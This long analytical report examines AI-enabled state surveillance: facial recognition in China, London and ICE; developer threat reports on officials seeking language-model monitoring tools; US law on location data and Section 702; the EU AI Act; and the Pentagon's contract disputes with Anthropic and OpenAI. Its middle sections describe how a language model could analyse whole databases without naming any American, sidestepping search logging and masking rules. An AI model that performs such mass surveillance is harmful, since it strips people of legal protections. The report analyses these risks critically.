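Supporters mostly defend these systems as a way to reduce crime, and the best evidence that they do also comes from China. In *Keeping an eye on the villain*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that crime fell faster between 2014 and 2019 in cities with denser camera networks, particularly crimes committed in public view. They estimate that preventing one crime cost about $6,373, which they consider very good value. Residents also felt safer and were more satisfied with the government.

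A city may install cameras because crime is rising, or because it is rich enough to reduce crime in other ways. Ma and colleagues therefore relied on differences in camera density that arose because some cities had camera manufacturers nearby before the expansion. This method works only if crime would have followed the same trend in cities with and without nearby manufacturers had the cameras not been installed, which is uncertain because a local electronics industry also brings jobs. The study also measured cameras rather than the AI that analyses their footage.

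The University of Oxford's *Surveillance cameras boost locals' sense of safety* describes a study of more than 22,000 camera purchases, in which greater spending on cameras made locals feel safer, but made migrants feel safer only if they had strong social ties.

### Live facial recognition in Britain

British police publish more about their results than most forces. In live facial recognition, cameras scan everyone who walks past, and software compares each face with a watchlist of people the police want to find. An officer who receives an alert decides whether to stop the person. London's Metropolitan Police reported these figures for the year to September 2025:

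| Measure | Number |
|---|---|
| Deployments | 203 |
| Faces scanned | about 3.1 million |
| Alerts | 2,077 |
| False alerts | 10 |
| Arrests | 962 |

The software gave one false alert for roughly every 315,000 faces. That rate is far lower than the one in a hundred in the smuggling example, and low enough that most alerts are correct even though very few passers-by are wanted. Many correct alerts do not lead to an arrest, because officers only want to check that some people on the watchlist, such as sex offenders, are following their court conditions.

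Earlier results were far worse. When South Wales Police used facial recognition at the 2017 Champions League final, 2,297 of its 2,470 alerts were wrong. Fussey and Murray, two University of Essex researchers, observed six of the Metropolitan Police's trials and reported in 2019 that they could confirm only eight of 42 matches. The software has improved since then, and forces now set it to require a closer match.

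False alerts still matter to the people they misidentify, and they may affect some groups more than others. Eight of the ten false alerts in the Metropolitan Police's figures involved black people. That number is too small to prove bias, as the force says, or to rule it out. In February 2024, officers near London Bridge stopped Shaun Thompson, a youth worker, after a false match and asked for his fingerprints. He later joined a legal challenge to the force's policy.

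In the leading ruling, from August 2020, the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had used facial recognition cameras unlawfully. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, had objected to their use near him while he was Christmas shopping and again at a protest against an arms fair. The force's rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras, its privacy assessment was deficient, and it had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased. The court did not ban the technology, and it accepted that the intrusion on Bridges himself was proportionate to the benefit.

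The 962 arrests are good evidence that live facial recognition finds wanted people, but they don't show how many of those people the police would have caught anyway, or whether crime fell as a result. Coverage clearly expanded, since police checked faces about 3.1 million times to make those arrests. They may have learned little about most passers-by, though, because the force says it immediately deletes the biometric data of anyone who does not match. The figures also don't show whether people stay away from protests where they expect cameras, which would be the most direct harm to political freedom.

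### US immigration enforcement

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) combines commercial tools with records that other agencies collected for different purposes. The Intercept's *The AI Doomsday Future Is Not Inevitable* (2026) says ICE uses Palantir's software to track down immigrants. Much of the detail comes from government contracts, court documents and reporting by 404 Media.

| Tool | What it does | Main data |
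|---|---|---|
| Mobile Fortify | Identifies a person from a photograph or fingerprints taken on an officer's phone | Government photographs, including those from border crossings |
| ELITE, from Palantir | Maps possible targets and scores how likely each address is to be current | Records from several agencies, including the health department |
| ImmigrationOS, from Palantir | Helps officials choose whom to arrest and follow each case to deportation | Immigration and other government records |
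| Flock licence-plate readers | Show where a car has been | Cameras run by local police and private customers |

ICE signed a contract worth about $30 million for ImmigrationOS in April 2025. The same year, it asked the IRS for the addresses of 1.28 million people and received about 47,000. Many of the people in these files had given their details to pay tax or get medical care. ICE could learn more about them from data that agencies already held, and counting cameras would not capture this expansion of surveillance.

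Illinois and Chicago alleged in a January 2026 lawsuit that officers had used Mobile Fortify more than 100,000 times. In the best-documented error, revealed in an Oregon court case, officers photographed a detained woman twice and the app returned two different names, both wrong. One case is not enough to estimate an error rate, but phone photographs taken in the street are often worse than the well-lit images on which developers report high accuracy, and the app searches far more faces than a London watchlist contains.

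A mistake can also do more damage if officers trust the app over other evidence. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said ICE officials had told the committee that officers could treat a match as definitive and disregard a birth certificate. The Department of Homeland Security defends the app as a lawful and accurate way to identify people. A quick, correct match can keep a citizen from being taken to a detention centre, but nobody outside the department can tell how often that happens without a count of wrong matches.

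These tools probably help ICE find people, since an up-to-date address is useful to an officer with a warrant. But ICE also received more money and staff over the same period, and public evidence does not separate the effect of the tools from the effect of those increases.

### Documented uses of language models

Most of the systems described so far recognise faces or link records. Evidence about language models is newer and comes from procurement documents, a few official disclosures, and developers' reports on their own users.

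OpenAI's threat reports contain the most specific examples. In February 2025 the company banned accounts, probably in China, whose users had asked ChatGPT to help debug a social media monitoring tool. Their sales material described a system that would look for posts about protests in Western countries and pass the findings to Chinese authorities. The tool seemed to run on other models, including a version of Meta's open-weight Llama, so banning the accounts would not have shut it down.

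In October 2025 OpenAI reported on users apparently linked to Chinese government bodies. One asked for help planning a system that would compare travel bookings with police records to warn of movements by Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. Another wanted promotional material for a tool to scan social media for political and religious content. OpenAI found no sign that its models had run either system. Its February 2026 report described a user with ties to Chinese law enforcement who had edited reports on a campaign to harass and silence critics abroad. According to those reports, the campaign involved hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, and it used other AI models as well.

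These cases are good evidence of what some officials want but weaker evidence of what they achieved, because the users were describing projects to a chatbot and may have exaggerated for their superiors or customers. The cases also cover only people who used an American company's service for sensitive work, which a careful agency would avoid. OpenAI chose which cases to publish, and it has a commercial interest in appearing vigilant and in drawing attention to Chinese misuse.

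Procurement documents provide independent evidence that Chinese police are adopting the technology. The Decoder's *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus* summarises a Financial Times investigation based on more than a dozen of them. Local authorities are adding language and vision models to old camera networks that were designed to find particular people. Officers can now search footage for a kind of behaviour or appearance by typing a description, such as a woman in a red hat. The systems can also raise an alarm when a crowd forms or someone on a bridge appears suicidal. The China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) describes a police patent and many similar proposals for predicting incidents from cameras, social media and social-service reports, though patents and tenders don't show that the predictions are accurate.

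In the United States, the Department of Homeland Security disclosed in its AI inventory that ICE uses a Palantir system with a language model to summarise tips from the public. The summaries save staff from reading every tip in full and may help them reach urgent ones sooner. They also make it practical to act on far more accusations, including malicious ones. In March 2025 Axios reported that the State Department was using AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders for apparent support for Hamas. Axios did not establish which kind of AI the department used, but the task resembles the open-ended search for opinions that language models make easy. Students who delete posts or skip demonstrations because of such a review would not appear in any count of arrests or revoked visas.

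## Checking what surveillance the law already permits

A lawful tool can still expand surveillance. Officials often defend a surveillance tool by calling it lawful, as the Department of Homeland Security does with its facial recognition app, and they may be right. But US law mainly regulates how the government obtains information and whom it targets. It has far fewer rules about how many people's records an agency may analyse once it has them. An agency can therefore expand surveillance by adding a language model to a database it already holds, often without new legal authority.

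### When police need a warrant for location data

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. Police generally need a warrant to search for evidence of a crime. A judge should issue one only if the police specify what they want to search and show probable cause, which roughly means a good reason to expect they will find evidence. Police do not need a warrant for something that does not count as a search, so disputes about new technology are often about whether using it counts as one. Since 1967 the Supreme Court has held that officials conduct a search when they intrude on something a person reasonably expects to keep private.

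A company's records about its customers used to fall outside this protection. Under the third-party doctrine, which the Court developed in the 1970s, people who gave information to a bank or phone company could no longer expect it to stay private. Police could therefore get bank records and lists of dialled numbers without a warrant.

The Court made an exception in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating a series of robberies had ordered a phone company to hand over seven days of a suspect's location records. The Court held that this was a search because the records revealed so much about his life and people can hardly avoid creating them. It also repeated Justice Alito's point from the 2012 tracking-device case that expense used to limit surveillance.

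*Carpenter* left open whether police could obtain location records for a shorter period without a warrant. The Supreme Court settled that question in *Chatrie v. United States* in June 2026. After a robbery at a Virginia credit union in 2019, police got a warrant requiring Google to produce anonymous location data for every phone within 150 metres during the hour around the crime. After two rounds of narrowing, Google gave them three names. The records placed a phone to within about 20 metres roughly every two minutes, whereas those in *Carpenter* placed a phone within an area of up to four square miles about 100 times a day.

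The Court held, by six votes to three, that the police had conducted a search, although the government argued that two hours of movements reveal little. Even a short record can show a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally, and police can pick the place and hour that interest them from a database covering hundreds of millions of people.

The Court sent *Chatrie* back to a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid, so it did not settle when a judge may let police search for everyone near a crime. Google had already moved the location records onto users' own devices in July 2025, and says it can no longer answer such warrants. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* points out that the ruling, which concerns data the government demands, does not address whether the government may buy similar data from a broker.

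### Buying the data instead

Federal agencies that buy location data say *Carpenter* applies only when the government compels a company to hand over records. *End-Running Warrants*, an article in a Yale law journal, quotes an official statement that the ruling does not require a warrant to buy or use commercial data for intelligence purposes. Tokson (2024), in *Government Purchases of Private Data*, found that most government bodies that had considered the question agreed, but some thought the Fourth Amendment restricted purchases. The Supreme Court has not ruled on the question.

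The agencies' position has some logic. Advertisers can buy the same data, and it may seem odd to require only the police to get a judge's approval. In *Surveillance for Sale*, Resch reports an opposing analogy from Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaign group. He compares buying the data to police without a warrant paying a landlord $100 for a spare key and walking into the tenant's home. Tenants have a right to privacy in their homes, and the analogy works only if phone users keep a similar right in data that a broker already has. The agencies dispute that they do.

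*Chatrie* helps the critics because the Court said that people do not really share their location with a company just by using ordinary services on their phones. Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, argue that it then makes little sense for the answer to depend on whether the government paid for the data. That seems a natural extension of the Court's reasoning, though judges could still decide that buying data on an open market does not intrude on anyone.

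They also expect the courts to be slow. Agencies keep their purchases secret, so the people affected rarely learn enough to sue, and the *Chatrie* ruling came seven years after the warrant. Immigration and Customs Enforcement also argues that its purchases raise no constitutional problem because the data carry advertising identifiers instead of phone numbers. This is unconvincing because a few known places and times are often enough to work out whose phone it is.

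### The 2024 framework for purchased data

A 2024 policy framework sets extra rules for intelligence agencies' use of commercially available information. It calls for stronger protection of "sensitive" data, but each agency decides which of its datasets are sensitive. A dataset qualifies if it has a "substantial" volume of information identifying Americans, or more than a minimal volume of information about Americans' activities that reveals a "pattern of life" over an extended period.

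The framework sets no numerical threshold for either test, and Just Security notes that it does not list location data as sensitive. Suppose an agency buys records for 400,000 phones, of which 20,000 belong to Americans. The agency could decide that 5% is not substantial. If each phone's record covers only a few hours, the agency could also argue that this is too short to show a pattern of life. The Supreme Court has now rejected a similar argument about data that police demand.

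Even when an agency classifies data as sensitive, it chooses which safeguards to apply, such as restricting access, requiring a written justification or deleting Americans' details. There is a case for this flexibility, since the data agencies buy ranges from shipping records to browsing histories. But an outsider cannot predict what the framework will require for a given purchase, or check afterwards whether the agency followed it.

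### How Section 702 works

Purchased data mostly record where people were and what they did. The best-known source for the content of their messages is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Congress passed Section 702 in 2008 to help agencies deal with terrorism and other foreign threats. It lets them obtain foreigners' communications from American companies without an individual court order.

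Suppose the National Security Agency (NSA) suspects a shipping agent in Istanbul of supplying weapons parts. The process would run as follows:

1. Once a year, the government asks the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, to approve the general categories of intelligence it will collect and its rules for handling them. The court does not approve individual targets.
2. An NSA analyst selects the shipping agent, who must be a foreigner believed to be outside the United States, and enters the agent's email address. Intelligence officials estimate that there were 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).
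3. The American company that runs the email account must hand over the agent's messages, including those to a customer in Ohio who buys tiles. Agencies call this incidental collection. The NSA has refused to estimate how many Americans' communications it collects in this way.
4. An FBI officer can later search the stored messages for the Ohio customer's name or email address. This needs no warrant, but the search must be reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence.

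Critics object most to the last step, because the government reads an American's messages without having to show probable cause. The surveillance court found the FBI's violations of the search rules "persistent and widespread". Officers had looked up political donors and people arrested at protests, according to Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*.

The FBI has since reported far fewer of these searches. Its count for Americans fell 94%, from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, though the 2025 figure was up from 5,518 in 2024. Stricter internal approval rules, which Congress wrote into law in 2024, probably helped. But the count includes only searches the FBI records as being for an American. The Brennan Center, a legal institute that campaigns for reform, has also warned that abuse of some of the FBI's search tools probably goes undetected.

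Courts disagree about whether these searches need a warrant. ARI's *Security Without a Blank Check* describes *United States v. Hasbajrami*, in which an appeals court held in 2019 that the Fourth Amendment applies separately to collecting messages and to searching them. In 2025 a trial judge in the same case ruled that a search for an American requires a warrant, just as police need one to search a phone they have lawfully seized. The surveillance court has taken the opposite view.

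### A search that names nobody

The rules on searching for Americans apply when someone uses a name, phone number or other identifier. In Ball (2026), *Congress is on the verge of enabling AI mass surveillance*, Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center argues that a language model could make these rules largely irrelevant. She says a model could analyse everything in the database, including all the Americans' messages. The administration could then argue that it had not searched for any American and that the restrictions did not apply.

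For example, an analyst might ask a model who is organising a protest, and the model could pick out the Ohio customer even if the customer's messages never use the word "protest". The analyst would not have typed the customer's name, so the system would have no search term to log. The FBI's official count could stay at 7,413 while a model examined the messages of every American in the database.

This is an argument about what the government could claim, not evidence of what it has done. The search software is classified, as are any decisions the surveillance court has made about AI. A judge might well treat a question about a protest in Chicago as a search for Americans, however the analyst worded it. It would be harder to object to a question about foreigners, such as who has been in touch with a smuggling network, even if most of the people it identified were Americans.

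Just Security identifies two other safeguards that a model could weaken. Intelligence reports normally replace an American's name with a label such as "USP1", and an analyst who wants the name has to file a request that the agency logs. A model may be able to work out the name from the rest of the report, as models did with redacted interviews. Agencies must also delete most information about Americans after five years unless a senior official finds that it has intelligence value. A model could draft thousands of justifications for keeping information, more than the official could examine properly.

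Section 702 is also the more closely supervised of two foreign intelligence programmes. Under Executive Order 12333, agencies can collect communications overseas in bulk without choosing a target, and no court supervises them. The NSA once recorded virtually every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for 30 days. Agencies almost certainly collect much more data under this order than under Section 702, and the FBI has no specific rules for searching it for information about Americans. Even a strict warrant rule for Section 702 would leave this data open to the same kind of analysis.

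### The lapse of June 2026 and the case for renewal

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, after Congress failed to agree on an extension. In *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, McDaniel (2026) reports that the two parties had been moving towards a three-year extension with moderate reforms. Talks collapsed when President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official known for attacking the president's opponents, as acting director of national intelligence.

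Collection has continued anyway, because the law lets it run until the surveillance court's annual approval ends. The court gave its latest approval in March 2026, and the Brennan Center calculates that that approval lasts until 17 March 2027. Until then, companies that refuse to hand over data risk a fine of $250,000 a day.

The intelligence agencies have a serious case for the programme. According to the government, Section 702 contributes to more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing. In November the director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the CIA director told Congress that delay would endanger people in the United States and troops abroad. Glenn Gerstell, a former NSA general counsel, said in June that he did not think the lapse was "a horrific risk", but that it was irresponsible to accept a risk Congress could easily avoid.

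These arguments support collecting foreigners' communications, which few of the reformers want to stop. They offer weaker support for searching those communications without a warrant for information about Americans. In 2023 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a government watchdog, reported that agencies had not shown such searches to be nearly as valuable as the programme overall. The board has since lost most of its members, and its *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) lists only one.

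Agencies also object to a warrant rule because they often search for an American at the start of an investigation, before they have enough evidence for a warrant, and because a threat may be too urgent to wait for a judge. ARI, an advocacy group that supports a warrant rule, replies that officers could still check whether a person appears in the database and would need a warrant only to read the messages. An emergency exception would cover urgent threats. This answers much of the agencies' concern, but not when the messages themselves would have supplied the first evidence.

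As of 9 December, the White House and Republican leaders wanted to put the renewal into a large package with the annual defence bill and government funding, according to Ball. That would make it hard to vote down. Congress had not yet voted on it. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports that two senior Democrats, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, support renewal before the new Congress arrives. Warner had been among the sharpest critics of Pulte's appointment. Reformers would rather wait for the new Democratic majority, which Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, expects to change the programme.

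Surveillance could continue after even a short extension of the law ended. If Congress renewed the law for six months, the surveillance court could issue a new 12-month approval just before the law expired, which would keep the programme going for about 18 months. A one-year extension could keep it going for two years, or most of what remains of Trump's term. Goitein adds that congressional leaders seldom allow a vote on surveillance reform unless a power is about to expire.

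### New rules from the president and Congress

The executive branch could also set rules for how agencies use AI on the data they hold. The Biden administration did so in 2024, though it left agencies to decide when many of the safeguards applied. On 5 June 2026 Trump replaced those rules with National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which requires agencies' use of AI to respect the Constitution and privacy law but doesn't specify how agencies should ensure this.

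The memorandum promised a framework of safeguards by September 2026. It is unclear whether the administration has issued one. If it has, it matters whether the framework covers purchased data and whether it treats a question to a model as a search for Americans when the question names nobody. A later president could also withdraw the framework as easily as Trump withdrew Biden's.

A law would be harder to undo. The *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026*, a bill that one Republican and three Democrats introduced in the House of Representatives in March, would extend Section 702 for four years and require a warrant to read Americans' messages. The warrant requirement would have exceptions for emergencies, people who consent, some defensive work against cyberattacks, and people already under a court order that authorises surveillance.

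The bill partly addresses Goitein's argument. It defines a search as using one or more terms to retrieve information by "manual or automated means". It would require a warrant if a term is associated with an American or someone in the United States, or if finding information about such people is a "significant purpose" of the search. A question about who is organising a protest in Chicago would probably require a warrant. An analyst who asked about a foreign smuggling network could still say that finding information about Americans was not a significant purpose.

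The bill also forbids officials to "access" protected information that a search returns. It is less clear whether an official who sees only a model's risk score for the Ohio customer has accessed the messages the score is based on. Congress could remove the doubt by stating that viewing a score or summary counts as access.

The bill's second part is the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which aims to stop the government from buying data that it would otherwise need a warrant to demand. An earlier version passed the House in 2024 with bipartisan support, but the Senate never took it up. In the 2026 bill, this part bans federal law enforcement from buying personal data, and a separate section restricts what intelligence agencies may acquire. City police departments could apparently still buy personal data.

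### Europe's ban and its exceptions

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places, except for three purposes. The first is to look for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. The second is to prevent an imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. The third is to find a suspect in a listed serious crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

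A country must first pass its own law to allow any of this, and a court or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop and delete the results. London's police, who are outside the EU, also use the technology to check that sex offenders are obeying court conditions, a purpose that would probably not qualify under the AI Act.

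The Act also forbids building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately copying faces from the internet or security cameras. It bans using biometric data, such as a face, to sort people by political opinion or religion, with a narrow exception for police datasets. The Act does not outright prohibit working out someone's politics from what they write, which language models can do fairly well, though other EU laws may restrict it.

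The largest gap is national security. The Act does not apply to systems that a state uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Because of the word "exclusively", a police force cannot avoid the rules by lending its system to an intelligence service. But the Act does not cover an intelligence service with its own system, and the EU leaves national security mainly to its member states.

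China's rules restrict companies more than they restrict the state. Its 2021 privacy law allows cameras and facial recognition in public places only where public security requires them, and requires operators to put up signs. Rules that took effect in June 2025 stop businesses from making facial recognition the only way to verify identity when another method would work. State bodies must also stay within their legal powers. But the government can interpret public security very broadly, and people have no independent court where they can challenge its interpretation.

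### One purchase under two legal systems

Take the police department in the earlier example, which bought location records for 400,000 phones and searched them with a language model.

| Step | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| An app collects a user's location | Few federal limits, stricter rules in some states | The user must give informed consent |
| A broker sells the records to police | Generally legal | Usually illegal, because the user did not agree to it |
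| Police buy them | Generally no warrant, in the government's view | National law must authorise it, and it must be necessary and proportionate |
| Police search them with a model | No general limit | Allowed only if strictly necessary when it reveals matters such as health or religion |

In the United States, the purchase would probably go ahead. The department would need a warrant to demand the same records from a phone company, but no federal law clearly stops it from buying them from a broker. The main obstacle would be a state law like Montana's, which in 2025 became the first to bar officials from buying such data without a court's approval. The federal reform bill would stop the FBI from making this purchase, but apparently not the city's police.

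EU law should stop the sale, because a user who lets a weather app see their location has not agreed to let a broker sell it to detectives. If the broker offered the records anyway, the police would need a national law that allowed them to buy data about 400,000 people, almost none of them suspects. In October 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that police generally need independent approval before they search the data on a person's phone. That case did not involve a purchase, but it would be strange if police could buy the location records of 400,000 people without similar approval.

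In practice, the EU's protection depends on enforcement against data brokers, which is weak. In 2024 a broker gave journalists at netzpolitik.org and the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk a free sample of 3.6 billion location points from phones in Germany. A police force that tried to use such data would risk losing in court. An intelligence service would face less risk, because EU privacy law generally doesn't bind it, even though it binds the broker. The service is subject to national law and the European Convention on Human Rights.

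## Limiting government use by contract: the Pentagon agreements

Even where the law allows a form of surveillance, a supplier can refuse to let a government use its product that way. For instance, US agencies believe they can buy location data without a warrant, but a developer can sell its model on the condition that it isn't used to analyse such data. The Pentagon's dealings with AI developers in 2025 and 2026 are the best test so far of whether such conditions hold. One developer insisted on its conditions, another accepted different wording, and two courts ruled on how the Pentagon responded.

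### From the first agreements to the designation

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, the companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting".

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest chronology of the Pentagon's use of Anthropic's models, based mostly on facts that neither side disputed. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed more than its public terms did, including analysis of foreign intelligence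 and offensive cyber operations. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare (roughly, weapons that choose and kill people on their own). The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance while these terms were in force, after 18 months of vetting.

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services, which meant Anthropic was asking for an exception to a general rule.

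On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might instead force it to supply Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence. Lin later noted that these threats contradict each other, since one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential.

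Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. OpenAI signed an agreement for the Pentagon's classified networks the same day and amended it on 2 March. The formal designation reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon technology chief who had written the memo justifying the designation, emailed Amodei about new contract wording and said, "I think we are very close here."

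They did not reach a deal. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for classified networks. If officials followed Hegseth's January order, all eight agreements allow any lawful use. But outsiders know little about the details. In September The Intercept was still waiting for the government to release any developer's classified-network contract except OpenAI's.

### How the wordings differ

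| Subject | Pentagon's standard | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI, 27 February | OpenAI, after 2 March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | Any lawful use | Uses that Anthropic's policy does not prohibit | All lawful purposes | Unchanged |
| Watching Americans | Only the law's limits | No mass surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information | No intentional domestic surveillance |
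| Purchased data | Only the law's limits | Not allowed for mass surveillance | Only the law's limits | Not allowed for deliberate tracking or monitoring |
| Autonomous weapons | Only the law's limits | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent control of weapons where law or policy requires a human | Unchanged |
| Intelligence agencies | No exclusion | Foreign intelligence analysis allowed | No exclusion | NSA and similar agencies need a new agreement |

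OpenAI's February wording added little to existing law. The ban on "unconstrained monitoring" would allow monitoring that was subject to almost any constraint, and OpenAI had tied even this ban to existing legal requirements. The clause on autonomous weapons applies only where the law or Pentagon policy calls for human control. To keep its models out of fully autonomous weapons, OpenAI relies more on running them only in the cloud, because it believes such weapons would have to run the model on board.

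The March amendment goes further, but several of its terms are open to dispute.

The amendment begins with the phrase "consistent with applicable laws" and then bans intentional domestic surveillance. A Pentagon lawyer could argue that the ban therefore doesn't cover any surveillance the law permits. OpenAI could reply that the law sets only the minimum restrictions. OpenAI's reading seems better, because otherwise the ban would add nothing to existing law, and because the next sentence restricts the use of purchased data, which the government considers lawful. OpenAI also maintains that later changes in the law cannot loosen the contract. The published text supports this for autonomous weapons, where it cites a Pentagon directive by date, but the published surveillance clauses don't tie the contract to the law as of a particular date.

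The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" cover an officer who sets out to watch Americans, but perhaps not one who searches for foreigners and also learns about Americans. Amodei had warned the Pentagon about this problem, writing that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". The wording has a practical purpose, because without it an analyst could break the contract by accident whenever a foreign suspect's file mentioned an American. The contract could have required staff to delete information about Americans found by accident, but the published clauses contain no such requirement.

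In surveillance law, **"U.S. persons"** are citizens, permanent residents, and most American companies and associations. A foreign student in Chicago is not a U.S. person, so the amendment would not protect the student from tracking.

The amendment is strongest on **purchased data**. It covers the "procurement or use" of commercial data, so it should apply even if another agency bought the data. An agency might still claim, unconvincingly, that records labelled only with advertising identifiers are not "personal or identifiable".

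OpenAI says the Pentagon "affirmed" that intelligence agencies like the NSA will not use its services. This promise is not in the two sentences OpenAI quotes as the new contract language, so it may not be binding. It may also not cover military units that do similar work. US Special Operations Command, which reportedly bought location data from the Muslim prayer app, is a military command, not an intelligence agency. The NSA could also sign its own agreement later, possibly in secret.

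### Testing the wordings on three uses

| Use | Any lawful use | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI, 27 February | OpenAI, after 2 March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking one named American with purchased data | Allowed, in the government's view | Unclear | Probably allowed | Forbidden |
| Profiling a purchased dataset to find foreign agents | Allowed, in the government's view | Probably forbidden if it covers many Americans | Probably allowed | Disputed |
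| Summarising a foreigner's messages, including those with Americans | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, but not for the NSA |

Suppose an officer at a military command asks a model to reconstruct an American protest organiser's movements from purchased location records. OpenAI's amended wording forbids this because it bans deliberately tracking Americans with commercial data. Anthropic's ban on *mass* surveillance might not apply to tracking one person, although its full policy may contain other limits. OpenAI's final wording therefore seems stricter on this use than the restriction Anthropic refused to drop.

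The result is different for the dataset of 400,000 phones, 20,000 of which belong to Americans. The officer asks which owners are likely to work for a foreign intelligence service, and the model scores all 400,000. The Pentagon could argue that nobody deliberately monitored Americans, and that scoring people once is not "monitoring." OpenAI could answer that the officer knew the dataset included Americans. Anthropic's wording does not depend on what the officer intended, and 20,000 people would probably count as "mass" surveillance, though nobody seems to have agreed on a number. The amended OpenAI wording would clearly forbid the officer from asking instead which of the Americans opposed a war.

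Neither company's contract does much to limit foreign intelligence work. If the shipping agent in Istanbul has written to a customer in Ohio, an analyst who asks a model to summarise the agent's contacts will also learn about the customer, and both companies allow this. If the analyst then asks for everything about the customer, the amended OpenAI wording should forbid it as deliberate monitoring. But the Pentagon could argue that the search is "consistent with applicable laws", since the government believes the law allows it without a warrant. Excluding the NSA would not help if the NSA had passed the agent's messages to a military command that uses OpenAI's models.

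### What the released documents show

OpenAI has published only extracts from its contract. The Intercept sued the government for more and obtained over 400 pages, which it reported on in September 2026. Many pages are heavily redacted, but they show that the 2025 agreements involved much more than buying software. The companies could receive briefings on military operations and threats. In return, they would advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy, take part in simulated scenarios and forecast the risks of their own products. Working this closely may give a developer some informal influence over how the military uses its model, but it also gives the developer more to lose by objecting.

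OpenAI's contract of 27 February lets its engineers work in "warfighting support settings". It also has a section called "System Oversight", which the government blacked out entirely. The released Google and xAI documents have no such section, but this is only weak evidence of looser oversight because the released documents do not include those companies' agreements for classified networks.

The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes the most disputed document, P00003, an expanded version of OpenAI's 2025 agreement. It required OpenAI to test and refine "mission models" for national security, defined as having "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that it rejected this wording when the Pentagon proposed it in a draft, and that the signed contract does not contain it.

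Some evidence counts against OpenAI's account. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nothing it received was marked as a draft. Another document, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI agreed to an expanded P00003. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the disputed version was the signed one. The lawyer withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, and subsequently said that version was not final. The Pentagon's denial is narrower than OpenAI's because it covers only "active" contracts. The 27 February contract has a section with the same heading, but the government blacked out the text.

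The government could settle the matter by releasing the final version of P00003. Its lawyer promised to do so but gave no date. It is quite plausible that the officials who released the files made a mistake, and both parties to the contract deny that they agreed to the clause. Even if the released version was only a draft, it shows what the Pentagon wanted.

The Pentagon may have had ordinary reasons for wanting fewer refusals. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests until Anthropic helped fix the problem. A soldier who asks how to dispose of a bomb also needs an answer. But a model that rarely refuses would probably also carry out a search that the contract forbids. The contract would then work only if officers obeyed it or someone noticed when they didn't.

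### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had based the designation on two laws. According to Lawfare, only one use of either law had been publicly reported before the dispute.

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 act |
| The risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, or acts that "otherwise manipulate" a system |
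| What Anthropic challenged | The designation under this law, Trump's order to agencies and Hegseth's order to contractors | The exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain |
| Result | For Anthropic, on 26 March and 27 August | For the Pentagon, on 25 September |

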